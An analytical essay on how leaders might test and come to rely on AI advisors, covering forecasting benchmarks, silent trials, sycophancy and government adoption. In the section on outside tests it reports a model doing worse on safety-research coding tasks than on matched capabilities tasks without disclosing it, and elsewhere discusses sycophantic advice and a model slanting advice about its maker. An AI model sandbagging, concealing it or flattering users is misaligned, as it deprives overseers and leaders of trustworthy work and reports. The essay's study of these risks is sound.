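Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the typical AI forecasting system as an ordinary frontier model inside a "scaffold", a program that leads it through a long research process. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability.

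The cleanest comparison with humans comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs regular tournaments between AI systems and a team of ten professional forecasters. The professionals' forecasts are hidden from the bots, so the bots can't copy them. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well:

| Season | Score of the bot team against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
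| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead over the bots had almost disappeared by summer 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the difference was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine of ten in the spring.

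In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and Cassi's system ranked above them for the first time on questions taken from prediction platforms. Earlier in the year, superforecasters had led the nearest AI on such questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where 50 is a coin flip and 100 is perfect, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. AI has improved faster than superforecasters expected. In a survey published in February and discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the benchmark by 2028.

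Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the July announcement. Its *Not So Fast* points out that ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' predictions in July 2024, from people who worked largely alone and seldom updated. Discussion and updating are normally a large part of how superforecasters work, and teams of them did well in the IARPA tournament. The criticism is fair, and the institute concedes that its comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also says Metaculus's professionals lead the bots "by a large margin", which was reasonable until mid-2025 but doesn't fit either tournament in 2026.

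Its stronger complaint is about copying. ForecastBench shows some systems the current market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price they were given, and none reliably beat it. The superforecasters didn't either, so this weakness isn't specific to AI. But it matters to a minister, because an AI has no public market price to copy when the question is whether a particular general will obey a secret order.

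Copying can't explain the Metaculus results as easily, because the bots never saw the professionals' forecasts, though they could still look up related markets. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who had argued a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best humans, now thinks it is close. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he notes that bots held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup. He works with a company that makes a forecasting bot, but his public change of mind makes his view a bit more persuasive.

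### What a forecast leaves out

These tests mostly cover events that resolve within months and leave a clear public record. One ForecastBench question was whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment says its clients bring harder problems, such as new geopolitical situations with little data.

Even a perfect forecaster could be a mediocre advisor, because somebody has to think of the options. Suppose a minister can impose a sanction now or wait three weeks while importers stockpile. Retaliation would cost 10 units without the stockpile and 4 with it, and waiting costs 2. If the chance of retaliation is 80%, the expected costs are

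- sanction now: 0.8 × 10 = 8
- wait three weeks: 0.8 × 4 + 2 = 5.2

Waiting is better whenever the chance of retaliation is above one third, so improving the minister's estimate from 60% to 80% does not change the best choice. An advisor can save 2.8 units by suggesting the stockpile, but its Brier score would not reflect that.

The cost figures also involve an unstated political judgment. The minister may care more about the price of phones than about the income of mining companies, or the reverse, and a forecast can't settle which is right. An advisor needs to find out what the leader wants and then say which option serves it best. Scoring such advice is much harder than scoring a probability. Experienced officials could grade pairs of memos without knowing which came from the AI, much as outside specialists graded MYCIN's prescriptions. This would test whether the advice looks good to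 experts, which is useful but weaker than testing whether it works.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the AI gives its advice alongside human advisors but the leader doesn't see it until the outcome is known. A ministry could run one like this:

1. Staff write questions that bear on real decisions, each with a deadline and a clear rule for what counts as a yes.
2. The human advisors and the AI get the same information, and each gives a probability without seeing the other's.
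3. An official who belongs to neither side stores both answers where nobody can change them.
4. The minister gets only the human advice and decides as usual.
5. The official scores both sets of forecasts as the outcomes come in.

A bad answer in a silent trial does no harm, because nobody acts on it. The AI can't distort its own score by changing a decision, but staff can still distort the AI's score, for example by talking the minister out of a sanction. Staff could also ask the AI what will happen if the minister does nothing, but they can score only the forecast for the option the minister chooses. The scored cases will be a skewed sample, because ministers tend to choose the options their staff expect to work.

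Metaculus's tournaments are in effect public silent trials, and they show both that the method is practical and how slowly it gives an answer. In spring 2026 the bots faced 297 scored questions in about 14 weeks, or 21 a week, so ten a week is realistic for short-term public events. The professionals answered 99 of these. The bots' score of −1.25 had a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. If the true gap were 1.25 points, Metaculus would need about

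7.84 × (18.15 / 1.25)² ≈ 1,650

shared questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. In practice this hardly matters, because a gap that takes 1,650 questions to find is too small to be a reason for rejecting the AI, which is also cheaper and faster.

Testing the AI on past events would produce hundreds of scores in an afternoon, but the outcomes may already be in its training data or in a misdated search result. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus doesn't accept such tests as proof that bots equal the best humans, partly because many of the studies report such leaks. The tests can still identify a bad advisor, since one that does poorly even with leaked answers is unlikely to do better without them.

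A silent trial also can't show what the minister will do with the advice. People who can adjust an algorithm's answers are more willing to use it, but they can also make a good forecast worse. The ministry would need a second stage in which the minister writes down a first estimate, sees the AI's estimate, and then gives a final one. Scoring all three estimates would show whether the advice helped.

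### Aides as go-betweens

Leaders who don't know how far to trust an AI may know how far to trust an aide. The aide can use the AI, check its advice, and pass on what seems sound. Presidents already receive intelligence this way, through analysts and briefers.

The main research on this arrangement comes from Britain. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Alan Turing Institute, examined how analysts should communicate trust and uncertainty when AI has contributed to an intelligence assessment. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned the study, and the researchers spent seven months gathering evidence across intelligence agencies, assessment bodies and other departments (Tsolova, 2024, *Centre for Emerging Technology & Security publish report on AI*). The commission suggests that British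 intelligence officials expected senior readers to receive AI's conclusions through analysts, and saw that telling those readers about AI's part was a problem to solve. The study predates the reports of leaders consulting chatbots themselves, where no analyst is present to add a warning.

How much an aide who screens an AI's answers helps a minister depends on which answers the aide rejects. Suppose the AI is right on 80 questions out of 100, and the aide rejects 10 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the right ones. The minister then hears 72 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so 88% are right. But if the aide instead rejects answers that would annoy the minister, say 16 right ones and 2 wrong ones, the share falls to 78%, which is worse than the 80% the minister would get with no aide.

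Go-betweens have sometimes made things worse, as when managers overruled a hiring test or an analyst passed on a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship. An aide who passes on AI advice should therefore include the exact question, the AI's answer, the aide's own estimate and what they checked. The ministry could then score the aide and the AI separately and see whether the aide's corrections helped.

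### Outside tests and different subjects

A leader can't easily judge a supplier's own evidence, so independent tests like ForecastBench are valuable. Outside testers can give many systems the same questions, and others can check the testers' work, as Dominus did. But most of the people arguing over the results have a stake in them. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, AI companies sell the alternative, and the Forecasting Research Institute runs the benchmark it is defending.

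The bigger limitation is that outside testers can't use secret questions, so they can only test an AI on subjects open to them. A good score on those subjects may be weak evidence of how well it does on others. In spring 2026 the bots beat Metaculus's professionals on questions with numerical answers (by 3.47 points) but lost on yes-or-no questions (by 2.51) and multiple-choice questions (by 5.02). These differences may be luck, because some of the groups were tiny. Only nine questions were multiple-choice.

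Stronger evidence comes from AI research, where performance can change with a task's purpose or the skill it needs. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on coding tasks presented as safety research than on matched tasks presented as work on AI capabilities, completing about 10% of graded items compared with about 16%, and didn't disclose that it was doing worse. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

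The first result is a particular problem for outside testing, because an AI that works less hard on tasks that raise ethical doubts might do very well on questions about trade and quietly do worse on questions about a blockade. A ministry should therefore keep a separate record for each important subject. With four subjects and an advantage of 0.02 in each, it would need 1,764 scored questions instead of 441. It could instead pool the subjects at first and look for any where the AI does much worse, because large failures can be detected with far fewer questions.

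Asking several systems helps only if they are good. In the summer tournament, a team of the ten best bots almost matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

### Stated uncertainty and explanations

The Atlantic Council's *AI agents promise a life free from friction* (2026) warns that fluent answers can make users feel falsely certain when the AI gives neither its uncertainty nor its reasons. A probability is an obvious remedy, and it has the advantage that a ministry can check it quickly. Suppose events to which an advisor gives a 90% chance actually happen only 70% of the time. By the same standards of proof as before, the ministry could expose this with about

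((1.96 × 0.30 + 0.84 × 0.46) / 0.2)² ≈ 24

such forecasts, where 0.30 and 0.46 are the standard deviations of a single outcome at the two rates. Serious overconfidence is therefore much easier to find than a small advantage over staff.

Forecasts can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that they come true as often as the advisor says they will, and still be useless. Suppose 30% of unstable governments fall each year. An advisor that gives every one of them a 30% chance of falling is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). A second advisor splits the same governments into two equal groups, gives one group a 50% chance and the other 10%, and is right about both rates. It is just as well calibrated but scores 0.17, and only its forecasts help a foreign minister decide which embassies to worry about.

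Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025) notes that researchers don't yet know how intelligence analysts use an AI's stated uncertainty, or how much it affects their trust and reliance. An AI advisor should at least give probabilities as numbers instead of phrases like "serious possibility", though a leader may still ignore them.

Explanations can show where a forecast came from. In a Financial Times test described by Good Judgment, an AI system was about as accurate as the market at forecasting US interest rate decisions. According to its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A finance minister who already follows the markets would know from this not to count the AI's forecast as a second opinion.

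However, an AI's account of its reasons may be no more reliable than the lists of sources that Bryson warned about. Staff can test an explanation by changing the facts. If the AI says it expects retaliation mainly because the rival retaliated last time, they can ask again with that fact reversed. If its estimate hardly changes, the previous retaliation was probably not the main reason.

### Trust won by flattery

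Sycophancy is the main way an AI advisor could win undeserved trust, because a leader can tell at once whether strategic advice is agreeable but usually can't tell whether it is right.

Suppose 60% of a minister's plans are good. A frank advisor endorses most of the good plans and some of the bad ones, while a sycophantic one endorses nearly everything:

| | Frank advisor | Sycophantic advisor |
|---|---|---|
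| Good plans endorsed | 80% | 95% |
| Bad plans endorsed | 30% | 85% |
| All plans endorsed | 60% | 91% |
| Chance that an endorsed plan is good | 80% | 63% |
| Chance that a rejected plan is bad | 70% | 67% |

The sycophant's approval raises the chance that a plan is good from 60% to only 63%. Yet a minister who thinks well of their own plans will believe that the sycophant is right 91% of the time. The sycophant's rare objections, however, are nearly as informative as the frank advisor's, so a leader should take an objection from a flattering chatbot seriously.

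Leaders may instead argue until the objection goes away. Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026) reports that chatbots give in when users push back on climate questions. Most executives in Capgemini's survey already respond to disagreement by going back to the AI. This is sensible if the AI changes its advice only in response to good arguments, but if persistence is enough, leaders end up turning a useful warning into an endorsement.

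The best current measurement is more reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Schwardmann (2026) studied 1,500 people making 30 kinds of decision, including moral and strategic ones. The AI was measurably sycophantic, flattering people and giving them more arguments for the side they already favored. Yet on average, its advice moved them away from their first leanings. The great majority of surveyed experts had predicted the opposite. The useful information in the advice outweighed the flattery, although making the AI more sycophantic weakened the effect.

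Schwardmann also found that people didn't prefer a more sycophantic AI, and that leading models weren't becoming more sycophantic over time. This is decent evidence against the idea that AI advice must reinforce its users' existing opinions. But it doesn't show that people made better decisions, because moving away from a first opinion helps only if that opinion was wrong or too extreme.

The participants also had less at stake than a president. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo discusses AI as a presidential advisor in TIME's *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor* (2026). Presidents may be harder to persuade than Schwardmann's participants for several reasons. Some people who disagree with a president are trying to undermine them, so a president can easily mistake honest dissent for disloyalty. Presidents have also learned to trust their own instincts by winning elections.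 And changing a policy after announcing it on television hurts a president politically, which is a risk no participant in an experiment faces.

A ministry can test an AI for sycophancy without waiting to see whether its forecasts come true. Staff could ask for the chance of retaliation in two separate conversations, saying in the first that they expect the rival to back down and in the second that they expect it to retaliate, without giving reasons for either view. If the AI answers 62% the first time and 78% the second, 16 points of its forecast depend on the user's opinion. Staff could run a hundred such pairs in about a day and repeat the test with every new model. They could also push back on answers they know to be right and count how often the AI gives in.

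An aide can reduce the problem further by asking the question before the leader has given an opinion, or at least without mentioning that opinion. This works badly with an assistant that remembers past conversations, because months of a president's questions could reveal the answer the president would like. A fresh account would fix that, but the AI would also lose access to everything useful it had learned about the president's aims.

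## How long would reliance take, and should it be hastened?

Most leaders who want to consult an AI advisor can start within months, but political leaders and military planners will probably need several years to rely on one regularly. Heads of AI companies may need less than two years. Governments have good reasons to speed up access and testing, but the case for speeding up reliance is weaker, because on many strategic questions nobody knows yet whether the advice is good.

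### How long earlier decision aids took

Some decision aids became routine within a few years, others took decades, and several never did:

| Tool | First useful result | Routine use | Lag | Main cause of speed or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude inside Maven, for targeting | 2023 | 2026 | Under 3 years | Trained users and a working system were already in place |
| Maven, for targeting | 2020 | 2024–2026 | 4–6 years | A sponsor and regular exercises |
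| Systems analysis in the Pentagon | 1953 | 1961 | 8 years | No sponsor until McNamara |
| Risk scores for bail in Kentucky | 1970s | 2011 | Over 30 years | Optional until a law required them |
| Percentages for probability words in US intelligence | 1964 | 2015 | 51 years | Little demand from senior readers |
| Program budgeting in US civilian agencies | Varied | Never | None | Analysts worked apart from the budget staff |
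| Bargaining models at the CIA | 1980s | Never standard | None | Analysts saw them as somebody else's job |
| The intelligence agencies' prediction market | 2010 | Never | None | No senior demand and no permanent home |
| MYCIN, for prescribing antibiotics | 1979 | Never | None | High cost and a poor fit with doctors' work |

The median lag for the five tools that became routine is eight years. If the four failures are included as endless lags, the median for all nine is 51 years. The median is a poor basis for a forecast because it changes so much when the failures are included.

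The nine cases are also a biased sample. People study them because they are well known, and a tool usually becomes well known by succeeding under a famous sponsor, as systems analysis did, or by failing in an instructive way, as MYCIN did. If a planning method had spread quietly through a foreign ministry in six months, hardly anyone would have written its history. All nine cases are American, and some of the dates are debatable, especially the starting point for Maven.

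The reasons past tools spread quickly or slowly are a better guide than how long they took. Tools spread fastest when a senior person demanded them and the users already had most of what they needed. John F. Kennedy's daily brief, though not a decision aid, is the extreme case, because his own aide had asked for it.

### Does a leader with a phone need an organization?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit AI's effects on society more than the speed of AI progress does. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years, so patients would not benefit much sooner unless testing also became faster.

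*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, made the stronger claim that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites research that similarly concluded that governments benefit from AI only once they change their structure, governance and culture.

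The opposing argument is that a prime minister with a phone can consult a chatbot without a procurement office, training course or new procedure. Peter Kyle and Ulf Kristersson were both consulting chatbots while in office within three years of ChatGPT's release. This argument assumes only that leaders are curious and own a phone, so it is more modest than what Kapoor and colleagues call "technological determinism", the view that superintelligence will remove every bottleneck.

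Both sides can be right, because they are describing different stages. A minister needs only a phone to consult an AI, but regular reliance usually also requires lawyers, officials and other ministers to accept the advice and act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make much the same distinction in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, arguing, according to the summary on the news site daily.dev, that meaningful integration takes time even when people get access to the tools instantly.

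Suppose a sanctions decision needs five people to take the AI's advice seriously, and each has a 70% chance of doing so within a year. If they make up their minds independently, the chance that all five do is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

A leader who can decide alone has a 70% chance. Real colleagues influence each other, so the true figure for the group probably lies in between.

How quickly leaders come to rely on AI therefore depends on the kind of decision. A president can order a raid after talking to a handful of people, while a budget goes through hundreds of people. This is a bit alarming, because the decisions AI could influence soonest are also the ones the fewest people check.

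Military targeting counts against the claim that safety-critical fields take decades to adopt AI. Claude was suggesting targets in a war less than three years after its public release. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that Maven's users had spent years preparing, and that the checks around the system never caught up. The outdated database entry behind the Minab school strike supports the second point, whether or not AI proposed the target. On this reading, organizational change still limits how quickly AI can be used safely, even if organizations no longer wait for that change before using it.

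### What does it cost to be a year behind?

Suppose a capability doubles every D months and a ministry's model is L months old. The ministry then has

1 / 2^(L/D)

of the newest model's capability. If D is 4 and L is 12, it has 1/2³, or one eighth.

The time horizon, a measure of AI systems developed by the nonprofit METR, which tests them, is currently doubling roughly every four months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve to show how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

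METR's first estimate of the doubling time, in March 2025, was about seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. GPT-5.5 could answer questions that take a person about three minutes, again with 50% success. The time horizon for answering this way has doubled only about once a year since 2019.

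The cost of a lag depends heavily on which of these rates applies:

| Age of the model | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 84% | 91% | 94% |
| 6 months | 35% | 55% | 71% |
| 12 months | 13% | 30% | 50% |
| 24 months | 2% | 9% | 25% |

The four-month doubling time looks fairly robust for METR's tasks. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Across that range, a 12-month-old model would have 10 to 15% of the newest model's horizon. The horizons themselves were much less certain. One plausible kind of error changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though an error that changed every model's horizon by the same factor would not affect the ratio between old and new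 models.

It is much less clear that the figure has any bearing on strategic advice. METR's tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It also found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with very different horizons.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, covers work closer to a minister's. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Advice about a blockade needs this sort of judgment, and nobody can check it automatically.

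A model with one eighth of the time horizon isn't necessarily one eighth as useful. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that increasing the time by the same multiple doesn't always add the same difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

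Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that such charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He calculates that, at 80% success, the time horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. Part of this gap probably comes from comparing tidy tasks with messy ones. But a minister's tasks are messy too, so the slower columns of the table may be more accurate.

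Forecasting shows more directly what a leader loses by lagging. In about a year, Metaculus's bots went from far behind its professional forecasters to almost level with them. A ministry using year-old AI in summer 2026 would therefore have had forecasts clearly worse than a good human team's, when it could have had forecasts about as good. The next year of delay may matter less, because some events are close to unpredictable and no forecaster can get much better at predicting them.

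An old model would also often lead to the same choice, since a better estimate matters only when it crosses the threshold for action.

The formula also applies only to someone stuck with an old model, such as a planner on a classified network. A prime minister who ignores AI until 2029 can then use the 2029 model on a phone, but will lack practice and a record of which subjects the AI is good on. Slow procurement therefore does more harm each year if AI keeps improving, whereas a leader who has been slow to use AI can start in an afternoon.

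### Estimates for the three groups

The ranges below are the author's estimates. Each covers the time from when AI can give useful advice on the kind of question at hand to when about half the group consults it or regularly relies on it. Each is meant to have roughly a two in three chance of being right.

| Group | Consultation | Regular reliance | What would shorten the lag | What would lengthen it |
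|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaders | 0–12 months | 3–8 years | A popular leader credits AI advice for a success | An inquiry traces a disaster to a chatbot |
| Heads of AI companies | 0–3 months | 6–24 months | A scored record in which the model beats the company's own executives | Proof that a model slanted its advice about the company |
| Military planners | 3–18 months | 2–6 years | A senior commander makes every planning team use it | A supplier withdraws its model in the middle of a campaign |

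The starting point depends on the question. It was around summer 2026 for short-term forecasts of public events, when the bots caught up with the professionals, but it may not have arrived yet for predicting the course of a naval war.

Some political leaders have consulted AI while it was still far behind professionals. Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson, for example, was asking chatbots for second opinions in 2025. Reliance will probably take much longer, because leaders with firm views give little weight to contrary advice, and critics attack leaders merely for consulting AI.

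Much of the change may come from new leaders replacing old ones. Suppose a fifth of heads of government leave office each year, and none of those in office now will ever rely on AI. If every successor does, the share who rely on it passes half in just over three years:

1 − 0.8ⁿ = 0.5, so n ≈ 3.1.

If only three quarters of successors rely on AI advice, the share of leaders who do takes about 4.9 years to reach 50%. If only half of successors do, the share never quite reaches 50%. A range of three to eight years allows for some leaders changing their minds and some successors being slow to adopt AI.

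The estimate for heads of AI companies has the weakest support. It rests on their early access to the models, their knowledge of them, and the embarrassment of overruling a product they sell as reliable. None of this directly shows what they do when a model disagrees with them about a release date.

The planners' range is based on Maven's four to six years and the shorter time Claude took once Maven existed. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) cites Wall Street Journal reports that the Pentagon also used Claude, through Palantir, to help with the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro. How Claude helped isn't public, so it could have done anything from translating documents to comparing plans. The range extends to six years, even though the software is already in place, because advice on a campaign is harder to check than a target.

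Outsiders will find it hard to check these estimates, particularly the ones for reliance, because leaders can hide that they rely on AI, and a planning staff can rely on it without its commander knowing.

### Vaintrob's case for faster adoption

A lag of several years would be fine if little happened in the meantime, but Vaintrob doubts that the US government can count on that. Her April 2025 essay is about the whole federal government, especially civilian agencies, but much of its argument also applies to leaders and their staffs.

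She expects AI to create emergencies too fast and too technical for agencies that don't use it. She also fears that companies with better AI will escape democratic control. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) similarly argues that regulated companies already have tools their regulators can't match, and that advanced AI could make this worse.

In 2025 Vaintrob had reasonable evidence that the government was behind in adopting AI. AI appeared four times as often in private-sector job listings as in public-sector ones, and public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts. She expected the government to fall further behind because the causes of slow adoption, such as scarce technical staff, old computers and little reward for taking risks, were unlikely to go away.

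She argues that adopting AI slowly now can lead to reckless adoption later. After a conspicuous failure or in a war, leaders may suddenly demand AI everywhere, and agencies with no experience will have little time to test it.

Suppose a system has ten serious faults. An agency that tests it for a year finds eight and leaves two. An agency that adopts it in a crisis has a month, finds three and leaves seven. The late agency may get a better system, though. If the newer version has n faults and a month of testing still finds 30% of them, the late agency is better off only when

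0.7n < 2, so n < 2.9.

Waiting is therefore safer only if developers remove most of the faults themselves. An agency that started early can also switch to the newer system, and by then will have staff who know how to test it. But an agency that has used AI for years without trouble may stop testing it carefully, a danger that Vaintrob also recognizes.

She doesn't recommend speeding up everything. No single lever controls how fast the government adopts AI, she points out, so it makes more sense to judge each measure separately. She prefers those that help with both speed and safety:

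- Agencies should buy AI through simpler procedures, and accept security approvals that other agencies have already granted.
- The government should hire and keep more technical staff, who can test systems and tell a good product from a bad one.
- Agencies should repair their data and computer systems before they need them in a hurry.
- Rules should separate low-risk uses from high-risk ones, and safeguards should be few and easy to follow, because agencies drop burdensome ones in a crisis.

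Vaintrob also wants to prepare for adoption staying slow and then suddenly speeding up. People outside government could assemble standby teams of AI experts for agencies to borrow in an emergency, and write short lists of the worst mistakes to avoid. Agencies would also need backup systems and people able to take over if the AI failed. In case the government stays largely ineffective, she suggests building up independent auditors and working directly with AI companies on safety.

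### Federal use since her essay

Federal adoption has sped up since Vaintrob wrote. Brookings counts more than 3,600 uses of AI at 41 agencies in 2025, 69% more than the year before and five times as many as in 2023. Clearer reporting rules probably explain some of the increase. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still pilots or at an earlier stage.

AI use is spreading unevenly through the public sector. More than 70% of staff at the Office of Personnel Management, the US federal personnel agency, use at least one language model (Jamison, 2026, *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*). But *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes more than 106,000 responses from public-sector workers about to take an AI course, 51% of whom had never used generative AI. People who sign up for such a course are more likely than their colleagues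 to be beginners, so 51% is probably too high for the public sector as a whole. Among the nonusers, 19% didn't know whether their employer allowed AI at work, which employers could easily fix by telling them.

Senior staff seem less reluctant about AI than their colleagues, at least at the personnel office. Its staff rated their AI tools at 17.9 on a scale from −100 to 100 that measures how readily people would recommend something, while the director's office rated them at 95.7. This is only a hint that demand can come from senior leaders, because a director's office is usually small and has reasons to like the director's projects.

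Safety checks have not kept up. Agencies must report on testing, monitoring and appeals for "high-impact" uses, of which there were 445 in 2025. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information. Agencies may have done tests that they didn't report. Still, this looks more like the rushed adoption Vaintrob feared than the slow adoption she was describing, and it happened without a crisis.

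A change in definition matters even more for AI advisors. The special rules covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome in 2024, but only AI that was "the principal basis" for one in 2025. Between the two years, agencies removed 32 uses from the stricter category, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. They gave the new wording as the reason for more than half of the 32 removals.

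An AI advisor leaves the decision to a person, so an agency can nearly always claim that the AI was not the principal basis for the decision. A system that persuaded a minister not to impose a sanction would have needed extra checks under the 2024 wording, but probably wouldn't under the 2025 wording, even if the minister had never rejected its advice.

### The price of hurrying

Vaintrob concedes most of the objections to her own proposal, and events since 2025 have strengthened several of them.

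Faster adoption can leave a government dependent on its suppliers. Jamison reports that agencies got ChatGPT for $1 a year but pay according to use from October 2026. Staff who had built ChatGPT into their work during the cheap year could not easily stop using it when the price changed. The personnel office offers several tools so that suppliers have to compete, which helps with the price but doesn't make staff less reliant on AI tools. Contractors also helped develop 72% of the operating federal AI systems that Brookings could classify, so many agencies may struggle to change their own tools without outside help.

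Few countries have rules that would protect them. In the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), only 26% of countries had frameworks for fair and accountable public procurement of AI, and only 18% had frameworks requiring governments to disclose the algorithms they use. Procurement rules can require a supplier to share enough knowledge for its customer to switch to another.

AI suppliers could also gain political influence, since they may be advising the officials who regulate them. Vaintrob suggests separating the people who buy AI from the people who write its rules. This would help with an ordinary conflict of interest, in which a department goes easy on a company it depends on, but not with slanted advice from the model itself, because a prime minister would get the model's advice either way. The government would need its own testers to catch that, and Brookings found only 160 federal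 listings for full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025.

The risk of unsafe use is greatest where adoption has been fastest. The American forces that nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake had plenty of AI but no common standard for checking it. Faster adoption alone would have given more analysts the chance to make the same mistake.

Faster adoption could also contribute to an arms race. Vaintrob warns that other countries may see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own, and that government demand could draw more money into AI development and leave less time to prepare for dangerous systems. She advises against treating AI as mainly a military technology, but the Pentagon plans an "AI-first" force.

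Suppose two rival headquarters each need three days to plan a response, and AI cuts this to three hours for one of them. The other will want the same speed. Once both have it, neither is safer than before, and leaders on both sides have much less time to notice a false report. There is little direct evidence of how strong this effect is, but it is a good reason to treat targeting and war planning differently from uses such as drought forecasting, which rivals have no reason to fear.

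None of these objections shows that civilian agencies should go slowly everywhere. A tax office that never learns to use AI will depend on contractors too, and will be worse at supervising them.

### When is it worth waiting for a test?

For a leader's own decisions, the value of waiting depends on how likely the AI is to be good. Suppose a minister makes 12 major decisions a year and gets 70% of them right. A good advisor would raise this to 80% and a bad one would lower it to 60%, so relying on AI would prevent or cause 1.2 mistakes a year. If there is an 80% chance that the advisor is good, relying on it at once prevents an average of

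0.8 × 1.2 − 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.72

mistakes a year. Now suppose a year-long silent trial would reveal for certain whether the advisor is good. A minister who waits gains nothing in the first year. After that the average gain is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 a year, because the minister drops a bad advisor. Waiting therefore costs 0.72 mistakes and then saves 0.24 a year, and takes another three years to pay off.

If the advisor has only a 50% chance of being good, relying on it at once has no benefit on average, so decision-makers lose nothing by waiting for the trial.

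Developers may replace the model several times during those three years, so quick tests that staff can repeat on each new model would be more useful than one long trial. Some mistakes are also much worse than others. A minister can reverse a badly timed stockpile but not a war, and a small chance of a war could outweigh decades of slightly better trade policy.

Leaders should use AI forecasts fairly soon for short-term questions about public events, where the evidence is good and most mistakes are reversible. For questions about a rival's secret intentions or the course of a war, they should start collecting AI forecasts early but not rely on them until someone has checked a good number against what happened.

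A leader's office can prepare for a crisis similarly. It could choose two models, name the aide who will question them, run the same hundred test questions on every new version, and record which subjects the AI has failed on. This would take a few weeks, which the office is unlikely to have once a crisis begins.
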